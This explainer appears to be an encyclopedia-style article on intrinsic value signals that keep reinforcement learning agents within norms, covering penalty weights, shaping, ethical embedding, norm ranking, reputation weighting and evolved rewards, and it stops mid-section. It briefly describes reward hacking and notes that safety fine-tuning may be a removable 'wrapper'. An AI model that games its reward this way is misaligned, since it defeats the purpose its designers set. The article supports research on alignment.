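# Intrinsic value signals for keeping reinforcement learning agents within norms in changing environments

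## What is an intrinsic value signal, and why would a learning agent need one?

An intrinsic value signal is a reward that a learning agent computes internally to score its own conduct against some value, such as fairness or keeping out of people's way. It exists alongside the task reward, which the agent earns for doing its assigned job. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. If the rewards don't reflect a workplace norm, meaning a standard that permits, requires or forbids an action in given circumstances, training gives the agent no reason to comply and may erase any compliance it once showed.

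### The learning loop

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building, where the staff expect it not to block doorways. At each time step the robot registers a state, which includes its position, its battery charge, whether it is holding a parcel, and who is nearby. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, such as rolling forward or waiting. The state then changes, the robot receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is 10 for a completed delivery and 0 at every other step.

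Training raises the expected sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*r*₄ + …

Suppose the robot can wait between jobs either in the doorway next to the parcel counter, where it can complete the next delivery at the fifth step, or in an alcove down the corridor, which delays the delivery to the seventh. With γ at 0.9, waiting in the doorway is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, and waiting in the alcove is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31. The robot therefore learns to wait in the doorway. The learning has worked correctly, but the sum it maximizes doesn't include the staff's norm.

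*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes how Q-learning, a common algorithm, learns such a policy. For every state and action, the agent estimates the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates as worse. The estimates fit in a table when the problem is small, but in a large problem a neural network produces them, even for states the agent has never visited.

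A penalty of 2 for stopping in a doorway changes the robot's arithmetic. The doorway is now worth 4.56, less than the alcove, and the policy shifts accordingly. As far as the learning rule is concerned it makes no difference whether an annoyed member of staff delivers the penalty by pressing a button or a component inside the robot works it out from the cameras. The on-board version is an intrinsic value signal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a weighted sum as one common way to combine an internal reward with an external one:

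*r* = λ*r*_int + (1 − λ)*r*_ext

The agent learns from the task alone at λ = 0 and from the internal signal alone at λ = 1. The example sets λ to one half, which weights the two equally.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

The term "intrinsically motivated" comes from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. Computer scientists have since applied the term to rewards of quite different kinds.

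In most of the technical literature, an intrinsic value signal refers to curiosity and related motives. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes a well-known design. One model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the size of its error becomes the reward, so the agent is rewarded for going where its predictions fail. A second model infers the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Training the two together gives the agent a description of its surroundings, and the training does not encourage that description to include things the agent's actions cannot affect. This keeps the agent from collecting reward by watching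 random noise.

Rewards like these help an agent explore, but they don't encode norms. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) cites a definition in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. Norms depend on that meaning. A robot driven only by curiosity might even be rewarded for blocking a doorway, because the reactions of the people it blocks are hard to predict.

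Other authors have biological needs in mind. Singh and colleagues describe the drive theory of the psychologist Hull, who held that behaviour serves to reduce deficits such as hunger and thirst, and that the reduction itself acts as the reward. Engineers have copied this by having a robot monitor its fuel level or temperature and rewarding it for restoring them to a safe range. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (2024) presents a more elaborate version that derives an agent's motives from Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) uses a similar five-level hierarchy, with adjustable weights on the needs that determine what the agent pursues. The term "innate values" can mislead readers, because in these works it means needs, and an agent can satisfy all its needs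 while treating everyone around it badly. Researchers also disagree about whether needs are intrinsic. The 2022 survey classes hunger as an internal but extrinsic motivation, because the drive starts inside the animal but what satisfies it comes from outside.

The usage most relevant to norms comes from work on moral behaviour in games. Tennant and colleagues define an intrinsic reward as one based on an agent's internal value, preference or principle, whereas an extrinsic reward comes from the environment. Their standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does, and agents that learn from the payoffs alone tend to end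 up defecting. A designer can change this by adding a moral term to the payoff, for instance a penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round.

Such a term is intrinsic only in the sense that the game does not supply it. People still choose the norm, turn it into a formula and set the size of the penalty. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the values as interchangeable parts that the system's user can supply. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) criticizes this line of work for often failing to explain where the extra reward comes from and for relying on an innate disposition of the agents. It adds that self-interested agents acting independently might have no good reason to adopt that disposition. Some researchers, as in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), use an evolutionary search to find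 the reward instead of writing it by hand.

Calling a value signal "intrinsic" describes only where it is computed and what it scores, and implies nothing about whether the agent cares about what is scored. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those for food, whose strength depends on how hungry it is. After two computational experiments, they concluded that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward.

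### Habit or signal

A designer who wants the robot to stay out of doorways can build the norm into the policy or into a signal. If the norm is in the policy, the robot heads for the alcove out of habit, because past training made that the preferred action. With a signal, the robot carries a lasting source of reward and penalty that continues to train the policy.

Researchers have built norms into both the reward function and the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents and sorted the papers by the component each one modified. They list 22 papers under the reward function and 8 under the policy, with three in both groups. These counts are only a rough guide to where norms end up, because much of the policy group uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent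 infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Also, if a designer switches off a reward after training, the agent keeps only the behaviour it has learned.

While the environment stays the same, an observer could not tell a well-trained habit from a working signal. The difference appears when the outside penalties stop but training continues. The robot still picks an occasional action at random, so it eventually waits in the doorway. Nobody penalises it, the delivery comes early, and its estimate for the doorway starts to climb from 4.56 back towards 6.56. Once the estimate passes 5.31, the robot prefers the doorway again and has lost the habit. If the penalty comes from an on-board signal, the signal deducts 2 points every time the robot makes this random choice, so the estimate stays where it was and the robot returns to the alcove.

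Singh and colleagues distinguish an animal's primary rewards, which evolution built in, from secondary rewards, which the animal learns to value because they predict a primary one. A secondary reward stops motivating the animal unless the primary reward keeps following it. The opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals without any such pairing, which is partly why psychologists concluded that the motive to explore is built in. This makes it plausible that a built-in signal would outlast a learned association in a machine too, but the evidence concerns curiosity in animals and has no direct bearing on norms.

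A signal also has limits that a habit does not. It changes behaviour only through training, so it cannot help a frozen policy, which no longer trains. Whether the agent keeps to the norm in new surroundings then depends on how well the habit carries over. Even during training, a signal corrects behaviour only after the agent has acted. In an unfamiliar building, the robot may obstruct several people before the penalties change its behaviour, which is tolerable for a norm about doorways but much less so for one against running people over. Finally, even a signal that scores every action correctly can produce a policy that pursues a different goal once conditions change, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

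### Four ways the environment can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters later. For norms, it helps to separate four kinds of shift because they cause different problems.

- New situations: the robot moves to a hospital where curtains divide the rooms, and neither its habits nor its doorway detector treats a gap in a curtain as a doorway.
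- Higher stakes: urgent parcels start to pay 30 instead of 10, which makes the doorway worth about 17.7 even after the penalty, against 15.9 for the alcove, and the robot goes back to blocking it.
- Absent supervision: the staff who used to penalise the robot go home for the night, and continued training on deliveries wears the habit away.
- Changed norms: the building manager decides that robots should now hold one particular door open by standing in it, and the old penalty goes on punishing what people have come to want.

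An intrinsic value signal is the most direct answer to absent supervision because it evaluates the agent's conduct in place of a human supervisor. In new situations, it helps as long as it still detects the conduct it is supposed to score. When the stakes are higher, the outcome depends on whether the designer set a penalty large enough to outweigh new rewards for breaking norms.

When the norm itself changes, the signal's persistence becomes a defect. Tennant and colleagues consider it an advantage that continuously learning agents can adapt as a society's morality evolves. An agent can do this only if its reward follows what people currently want. If the reward formula is fixed, further training only makes the agent better at obeying the old rule.

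### Between written rules and human feedback

Tennant and colleagues arrange methods for building morality into machines along a continuum, extending a distinction drawn by Wallach and colleagues. At the top-down end, people impose explicit rules on the system. Such rules are easy to inspect, and regulators can check behaviour against them. But it is very hard to write a rule that covers every case in an open-ended world, and rules can contradict each other. Tennant and colleagues cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot's laws conflicted and it stood still while its human colleagues were in danger. Experimenters have since reported similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots.

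At the bottom-up end, the system infers values from data without anyone stating a principle. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's outputs and the rankings supply the reward for further training. This can capture preferences that people would struggle to put into words. But it needs a lot of data, offers no guarantees, and is open to reward hacking, where an agent raises the measured reward without serving the purpose behind it. The survey also cites a suggestion that such fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unaltered model, and that later training could easily undo the wrapper. If that is right, the language model has the same weakness as the delivery robot that learned the alcove as a habit.

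In hybrid methods, which fall between top-down and bottom-up ones, people state the principle and the agent learns how to act on it. The survey's most top-down hybrid is a supervisor program that checks the agent's available actions against norms written in formal logic and removes the forbidden ones before the agent chooses. If no available action satisfies every norm, the supervisor uses a less strict set. The survey's most bottom-up hybrid is Constitutional AI, in which language models judge another model's answers against written principles and their judgements are used to train a reward model. Intrinsic moral rewards fall between these two. The reward formula is short enough for a person to read and dispute, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions score well under it.

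Tennant and colleagues favour the hybrid region, and their survey, subtitled "a Manifesto", should be read as advocacy. Their argument that an explicit moral reward reduces reward hacking holds only to the extent that the formula captures the value, and a designer can get a formula wrong as easily as a rule. A more basic difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that moral rewards of this type need a clear numerical payoff, and some also need a short list of distinct actions. A two-player game has both, but most real work has neither. The survey leaves open how to obtain that structure in open-ended tasks while keeping control over which morality the reward encodes.

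## How can a norm be written into the reward, and how strong must it be?

The usual way to write a norm into the reward is to score the agent's conduct separately and add the score to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + *w* × norm reward

The norm reward is negative when the agent breaks the norm, and it can be positive for praiseworthy conduct. The weight *w* sets how much the norm counts relative to the task. The total reward is again a weighted sum of internal and external rewards, with the task's weight fixed at 1.

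How large *w* must be depends on what the agent can gain by breaking the norm. The parcel robot gained about 1.25 by waiting in the doorway, so any penalty above that keeps it out until urgent parcels raise the gain.

### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turns several moral theories into reward formulas. Its agents play 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and learn by Q-learning. Before each move, an agent observes both players' previous moves.

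The deontological agent follows a rule about how to act, whatever the consequences. It receives −ξ if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, close to the highest payoff in any of the three games they studied. The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. Two other agents represent the virtues of kindness and equality. The kindness agent receives ξ whenever it cooperates, and the equality agent receives a score between 0 and 1 for how equal the two payoffs are. A mixed agent combines the two virtues.

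The table gives the rewards that depend only on the current round.

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Agent's payoff | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The formulas encode different norms. The equality reward is as high when both players defect as when both cooperate. The agent receives the kindness reward for cooperating, even with an opponent who always defects. The deontological reward does not depend on how the agent treats an opponent who has just defected.

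The moral agents in this study learn only from the moral reward, so the game's payoffs matter only where the reward formula includes them. An agent that gains nothing from defecting has reason to avoid it whether the penalty is 0.1 or 5. The size of the penalty matters once the agent also has a task to perform.

### The penalty threshold

Suppose the agent receives both its ordinary payoff and the deontological penalty, and the opponent's moves don't depend on what the agent does. Defecting then earns 1 extra point in every round, but it also incurs a penalty of ξ if the opponent cooperated in the previous round. The net gain in that case is 1 − ξ, so any penalty above 1 makes the agent follow the norm and cooperate. If the opponent defected in the previous round, there is no penalty and the agent defects, so with ξ above 1 it ends up copying the opponent's previous move.

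A penalty of 3 comfortably exceeds the gain from defecting when that gain is 1 point. If all the payoffs are multiplied by 4 and the penalty stays at 3, defecting gains 4 points and loses 3, so the agent gets more reward by violating the norm, even though neither the norm nor the signal has changed. These thresholds are calculated from the reward definitions, and Tennant and colleagues did not report them as results.

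With the utilitarian reward, by contrast, the weight needed for cooperation stays the same when all payoffs are scaled up. When the agent defects, it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the sum of their payoffs falls by 1. If the agent receives its own payoff plus *w* times the sum, defecting changes its total by 1 − *w*, so it does better by cooperating when *w* is above 1. Multiplying every payoff by 4 makes the change 4 − 4*w*, which leaves the threshold at 1 because the harm to the opponent grows in proportion to the agent's gain.

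That protection disappears if only the agent's own payoffs increase. If they are four times the original, the agent gains 4 points by defecting and the opponent still loses 2. The sum rises by 2, so defecting earns the higher utilitarian reward. A utilitarian may accept that outcome, but a designer who wants an agent that never exploits cooperators needs a different formula.

The threshold also depends on the opponent. If the opponent copies the agent's last move, one defection gains the agent 1 point now and loses it 2 points in the next round. Cooperation is therefore the better policy even without a penalty if the discount factor is above one half. An agent trained among such opponents could appear to value the norm itself, then start defecting against opponents that don't retaliate.

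### Why a shaping term cannot enforce a norm

Some additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged at any weight. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this class in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and the agent receives an extra reward at every step:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the designer gives the doorway a potential of −2 and every other place a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9. The robot receives a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering the doorway. If it leaves on the next step, it receives a reward of 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting and cancels the penalty. If it stays longer, it receives 0.2 for each step it waits and 2 when it leaves, and the discounted total is again 1.8. Even if it never leaves, the discounted rewards for waiting add up to 1.8.

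Over a whole run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the potential of the starting state. Every policy gets the same addition, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

This helps speed up learning, because the designer can reward progress towards a distant goal without changing what the agent ends up doing. But a norm signal has to change the ranking of policies whenever the top-ranked one breaks the norm. The robot's original penalty of 2 works because no later reward cancels it. A designer who penalizes an agent for entering a forbidden state and rewards it for leaving may have accidentally built a shaping term.

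### Computing a sufficient weight

If the weight on the norm reward must exceed what an agent can earn by breaking a norm, a designer who knows the environment can calculate that weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, call this step "ethical embedding". Their norm reward gives −1 for each broken norm and a bonus of up to 1 for a praiseworthy action that goes beyond what the norms require.

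In their example, an agent walking to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or take the time to carry it to a bin. Hitting the pedestrian breaks a norm and using the bin earns the bonus. Reaching the destination pays 20, and every other step costs 1. Three policies turn out to be best at some weight:

| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected norm reward | Best when *w* is |
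|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.5 | below about 5.2 |
| Never hit the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | between about 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the two most ethical policies. Using the bin lowers task reward by 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 and raises norm reward by 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12, so the threshold is 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. With the weight at 7.1, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned to use the bin.

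Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight always exists under certain assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and actions, and at least one policy must satisfy all the norms while earning the maximum bonus. The norms must not contradict each other, so the method does not cover genuine moral dilemmas. The agent's learning algorithm must also find an optimal policy. Under these assumptions, every optimal policy in the new environment is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

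The guarantee holds only for the environment for which the designer computed the weight. If the task rewards in the example double, the threshold for using the bin rises from 7 to 14 and the threshold for sparing the pedestrian rises to about 10.5, so an agent with a weight of 7.1 throws rubbish at people again. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to alter the original environment as little as possible. At that weight, even a 2 per cent rise in the task rewards means the bin policy is no longer optimal.

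A much larger weight would be safer if the stakes rise, and the proof allows it. But mistakes in the norm reward do more harm as the weight grows. If the signal sometimes flags innocent behavior, a robot facing a very heavy penalty may learn to avoid the whole corridor.

Weighted sums also restrict which compromises an agent can reach. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of methods that handle several rewards at once, point out that some reasonable trade-offs are not optimal under any weight. Suppose full violation earns 10 for the task and −10 for the norm, mild violation earns 4 and −5, and full compliance earns 0 and 0. Full violation scores highest when the norm's weight is below 1, and full compliance scores highest when it is above 1. Mild violation never scores highest, although it is better than full violation on the norm and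 better than compliance on the task. As the task rewards grow relative to the norm penalties, the agent therefore switches directly from full compliance to full violation.

Fairness can be even harder to express as a weighted sum. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that should neglect neither of its two customers, so its score is the smaller of the two customers' delivery totals. A truck that always makes the same choice in the same situation keeps serving one customer and scores 0. To do better, it must keep track of whom it has served, but rewarding each delivery separately does not encourage this.

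### Ranking the norm above the task

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by having the agent consider the norm first and the task second. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested this approach alongside a weighted sum.

Her method also determines when to apply a penalty. Real rules have definitions and exceptions. For example, traffic law may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light and count a right turn as proceeding, but still permit a right turn when it is safe. Neufeld writes such rules in a formal logic that handles exceptions. At each step, a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated premises, checks whether the rules forbid the agent's action in its current state. Her non-compliance function gives a fixed penalty *p* if the action is forbidden and 0 otherwise.

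Neufeld proves that the size of *p* does not affect which policies count as ethical. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's norm score, so the policy with the best score stays the same. This is consistent with the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in a weighted sum the product of *w* and *p* still has to outweigh the gain from violation, and somebody has to find a suitable *w*.

The ranked method needs no such weight. The agent keeps two estimates for each action, one of future penalties and one of future task reward. It first selects the actions with the smallest estimated penalties, then picks the one of those with the highest estimated task reward. The parcel robot would choose the alcove whether the reward for a parcel was 10 or 10,000, because the task estimate only breaks ties.

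The method's reliance on ties is also its practical weakness. In a small problem, where the estimates fit in a table, two harmless actions can both have a penalty estimate of exactly 0. When a neural network produces the estimates, small errors will probably break the tie, and the agent may choose based on those errors and neglect its task. Neufeld left the ranked method out of her tests with approximate estimates in a larger maze.

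Neufeld's main experiment used a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a grid of 5 by 3 squares. Eating the ghost while it is vulnerable earns 200 points, but the rules require Pac-Man to be benevolent and count eating a ghost as eating a person. She trained each agent on 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000 more. She also ran the tests with a supervisor that removes forbidden moves during play.

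| Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task and norm rewards | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Task and norm rewards | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked methods learned the same policy, so one row covers both. The norm reward removed about five sixths of the violations. Most of the rest were avoidable, since they disappeared when the supervisor was on. The supervisor on its own prevented every violation but made the agent play far worse, because the agent had learned a strategy that depended on moves it could no longer make. Combining the norm reward with the supervisor worked best, because the agent learned to take the norm into account when planning and the supervisor blocked the remaining violations.

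Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another one. For example, a robot shouldn't block a doorway, but if it does, it should at least move when someone asks. Once the first duty is broken, Neufeld's function can give every remaining action the same penalty, so the agent has no incentive to choose the least bad one. She suggests graded penalties as a possible remedy and leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without the supervisor.

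In constrained optimisation, the agent instead maximises its expected task reward while keeping its expected total of violations below a limit *d*. A common method is to adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is within it. If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma quadrupled, the penalty would rise past 4 without anyone having to foresee the change.

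This works only while training continues and something keeps counting violations. A limit on the expected total also lets the agent concentrate its permitted violations where breaking the norm earns the most reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add that such constraints cannot express a ranking of objectives like the one their method ensures.

### Weighting the reward by reputation

The methods so far subtract something for bad conduct or rank it below good conduct. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead makes bad conduct reduce the agent's task reward. Here *w* is no longer a fixed weight but the agent's reputation, a number between 0 and 1 that changes with its conduct. If the task reward *r* is positive, the agent receives *w* × *r*. If *r* is negative, it receives (2 − *w*) × *r*, so the negative reward is doubled when the agent's reputation is 0.

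A serious violation drops the reputation to 0 at once. Good conduct then restores it, slowly at first and faster as it rises. After each compliant step the new reputation is

*w* + α(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001

up to a maximum of 1. The designer sets α, which controls how quickly the agent is forgiven. With α at 10, four compliant actions restore a reputation of 0 to 1, passing through 0.001, about 0.012 and about 0.141 on the way.

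Varys and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that must reach a goal worth 100 points and should stay off a lawn. They compare the discounted returns of three routes.

| α | Steps to recover | Most lawn | Some lawn | No lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With quick forgiveness, the agent crosses the lawn and restores its reputation before it collects the prize. The compliant route becomes the best only when recovery takes nine steps. Slower forgiveness never reduces the value of the compliant route, so a designer can keep lowering α until that route is best.

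Because the reputation multiplies the task reward, raising all the task rewards together doesn't make breaking the norm worthwhile, as it could with the fixed penalty. If every task reward in the table quadruples, all the returns quadruple and their order stays the same. But the method can still fail if the agent has enough time to recover its reputation before it reaches the goal. In a larger garden, with a longer walk between the lawn and the goal, crossing the lawn could again give the higher return. Varys and colleagues advise setting α low enough to cover the length of a compliant route when rewards are rare, which requires the designer to know how long such routes will be.

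They also tested the method in a traffic simulator, where a car earned more reward for crossing a junction quickly. Written rules covered the speed limit and right of way, and the system replaced any forbidden speed with the nearest permitted one. A model learned unwritten norms about acceleration from examples of driving. With written rules alone, the car accelerated aggressively and crossed in about 150 time steps, compared with 217 to 225 for the example drivers. With learned norms alone, it drove through the junction without stopping. With both kinds of norm and slow forgiveness, it took about 225 steps, and its driving did not differ significantly from the examples in a statistical test.

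The result is weaker than it may sound because the "human" drivers were simulated and the researchers tried several values of α before one matched. The experiment still makes a good case for enforcing safety rules with a filter and encouraging manners with a reward.

### An early attempt to learn the norm from stories

A formula needs a clear definition of the violation, which is hard to give for norms such as politeness. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) took its norm signal from a text classifier. Earlier work had trained the classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Given a description of an action, the classifier gave separate scores for how normative and how non-normative the action sounded.

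The researchers tried three ways of using these scores:

- The first agent multiplied the task reward by the normative score.
- The second multiplied the task reward by the normative score minus the non-normative score, which could turn a reward into a penalty.
- The third left the task reward alone and used the difference between the scores to re-rank the available actions before each choice, a technique called policy shaping. Despite its name, it is unrelated to potential-based shaping and does change what the agent does.

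They tested the agents in three text-based worlds. In one, the agent played a superhero who could stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. The first two agents almost always took the peaceful route, while the policy-shaping agent preferred it less consistently. In another, the agent played a post office clerk who earned reward for stamping forms and lost chances to earn it by helping people. The first two agents almost never helped. Their formulas suggest one reason. They multiply the task reward by the score, and helping a customer earned no task reward, so the result was 0 however good the score.

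Al Nahian and colleagues report that the policy-shaping agent behaved 2 to 6 times more normatively throughout training, measured by the share of its actions that they had labelled normative. But it earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score. It is unclear how normatively it would have behaved at an equal task score, although the researchers say a designer could adjust the strength of the effect.

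The wording of the descriptions strongly affected the agent's behavior. Fifty crowd workers wrote descriptions of the actions, and the researchers kept three for each. In the superhero world, the second agent learned to behave well with two of the three sets of descriptions. With the other set, the classifier got some actions the wrong way round, and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad conduct. The signal was unreliable. On average, annoying one's teammates scored higher as normative (0.345) than as non-normative (0.218), while walking south scored lower as normative (0.279) than as non-normative (0.365).

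The classifier used language models from 2018 and 2019, so its error rate is weak evidence of how a current model would handle the same descriptions. The dependence on wording is a more general concern, because such a signal scores a description of the act, and whoever writes the description can influence the score. Later researchers have applied moral rewards directly to language-model agents.

### Does a penalty turn a requirement into a price?

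A person who accepts that stealing is forbidden doesn't steal whenever the goods are worth more than the fine. An agent trained on a weighted sum behaves more like someone who does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a penalty of 3, it cooperates with a cooperator when it gains 1 from betrayal and betrays when it gains 4. According to this objection, the designer meant to impose a requirement but has only penalized breaking it.

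*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws a distinction that makes this objection more precise, though the paper doesn't raise the objection itself. Metanormative theory studies the concepts that moral, legal and prudential standards share. It separates evaluative concepts such as good and bad, which come in degrees, from deontic concepts such as required and forbidden, which either apply to an act or don't. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward cannot represent a requirement, because a reward is a number that can be larger or smaller. At most it can express how good or bad an act is in some respect, or a reason for or against the act.

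They do allow that an action can count as required because it belongs to the policy that is optimal under a moral reward function. A defender of penalties can therefore reply that the requirement applies to the policy, and that the reward values are only the means of producing it. If the penalty exceeds every available gain, the agent never breaks the norm and behaves as it would under a prohibition. Ethical embedding guarantees this, but only in the environment the designer analysed. If the gains from breaking the norm grow beyond those the designer considered, the agent's conduct again depends on whether the penalty outweighs them, so the objection holds for fixed penalties under distribution shift.

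Ranking the norm above the task answers the objection more fully because no amount of task reward can then make up for breaking the norm. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of keeping moral rewards separate from task rewards. They criticize an earlier Pac-Man agent whose supposedly ethical reward combined credit for playing well with a penalty for eating ghosts, because such a mixture gives no principled basis for calling any behaviour moral. But they object to putting several values in one fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than another person's welfare.

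Written exceptions can handle some of these reversals. In Neufeld's logic, a designer can specify that a parent may break the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, and the agent then receives no penalty for speeding. But someone has to think of each exception in advance, and an agent in a new environment will meet cases that nobody considered.

Another reply is that many norms should be open to trade-offs, but that it matters what they are traded against. Someone who gives up a dinner to save a child weighs one moral reason against another. An agent that blocks a doorway because parcels now earn a reward of 30 weighs a norm against its own task reward, and a higher reward doesn't by itself make the obstruction more justified. A design could therefore weigh norms against each other in one moral reward and rank that reward above the task reward. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar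 arrangement, in which the agent chooses, from among the moral policies, the one that best serves its own goals. They see this as the natural reading of a system that always places achievement last. Under such a design, if urgent parcels carry medicine, that should count as a moral reason in its own right, and someone has to set its weight.

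## Where could innate values come from, and do they hold when the world changes?

A designer can write an innate signal by hand, as with the moral formulas for the Prisoner's Dilemma, or find one by search. The search trains agents on many different reward functions and keeps the functions whose agents do well. Natural selection presumably gave animals hunger and pain in much the same way. With a search, nobody has to state the value as a formula, but the result reflects the environments in which the search took place.

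### Two levels of adaptation

The process consists of one loop inside another:

1. The outer loop produces a set of candidate reward functions.
2. Each candidate goes to a newborn agent, which spends its lifetime learning to raise that reward. This inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. The outer loop scores the whole lifetime by a separate measure, called fitness, such as the number of offspring or of parcels delivered.
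4. It keeps the candidates with the highest fitness, makes slightly altered copies of them, and starts again.

The agent learns only from the reward it inherited and never receives its fitness score. That reward stays the same for the agent's whole life unless the designer lets the reward keep changing during deployment.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why some of an animal's motivation must be innate. If learning changes the animal's behaviour, some evaluation must guide the learning. The animal may have learned that evaluation too, but then another evaluation must have guided that learning. The regress stops only at an evaluation the animal did not learn.

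*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulation of both loops, using a method called evolutionary reinforcement learning. Simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees for shelter. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network, which stayed fixed for the creature's life, scored how good its situation was based on what it sensed. The action network chose the creature's moves. Training made a move more likely in similar situations if the score rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and those that starved or met a carnivore died, so selection happened without a fitness formula written by the experimenters.

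Populations that combined learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of the two. This makes sense, because a creature that learns from a bad evaluation gets better at the wrong things, while one that cannot learn cannot adjust to its surroundings. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit. It prospered at first but eventually died out.

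An innate evaluation can decay even while a population seems to be doing well. In simulations based on Ackley and Littman's design, Batali and Grundy found that behaviour which early generations had to learn sometimes became increasingly innate in later ones. An agent born with the right behaviour doesn't need its evaluation to learn it, so a mutation that spoils the evaluation does little harm and selection against it is weak. If the world then changed, the agents would have to learn again using an evaluation that no longer worked.

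Ackley and Littman's creatures had an advantage because their evaluation network received signals for their own health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such signals. Their worlds had 16 states, each represented by four binary digits. In the easiest world, every action flipped a digit, and fitness was highest when exactly two digits were 1. Accurate evaluations evolved only in some cases. Even the successful ones tended to misrepresent the world systematically, and these distortions often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.

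### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the outer search a precise definition. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

*r*\* = argmax over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

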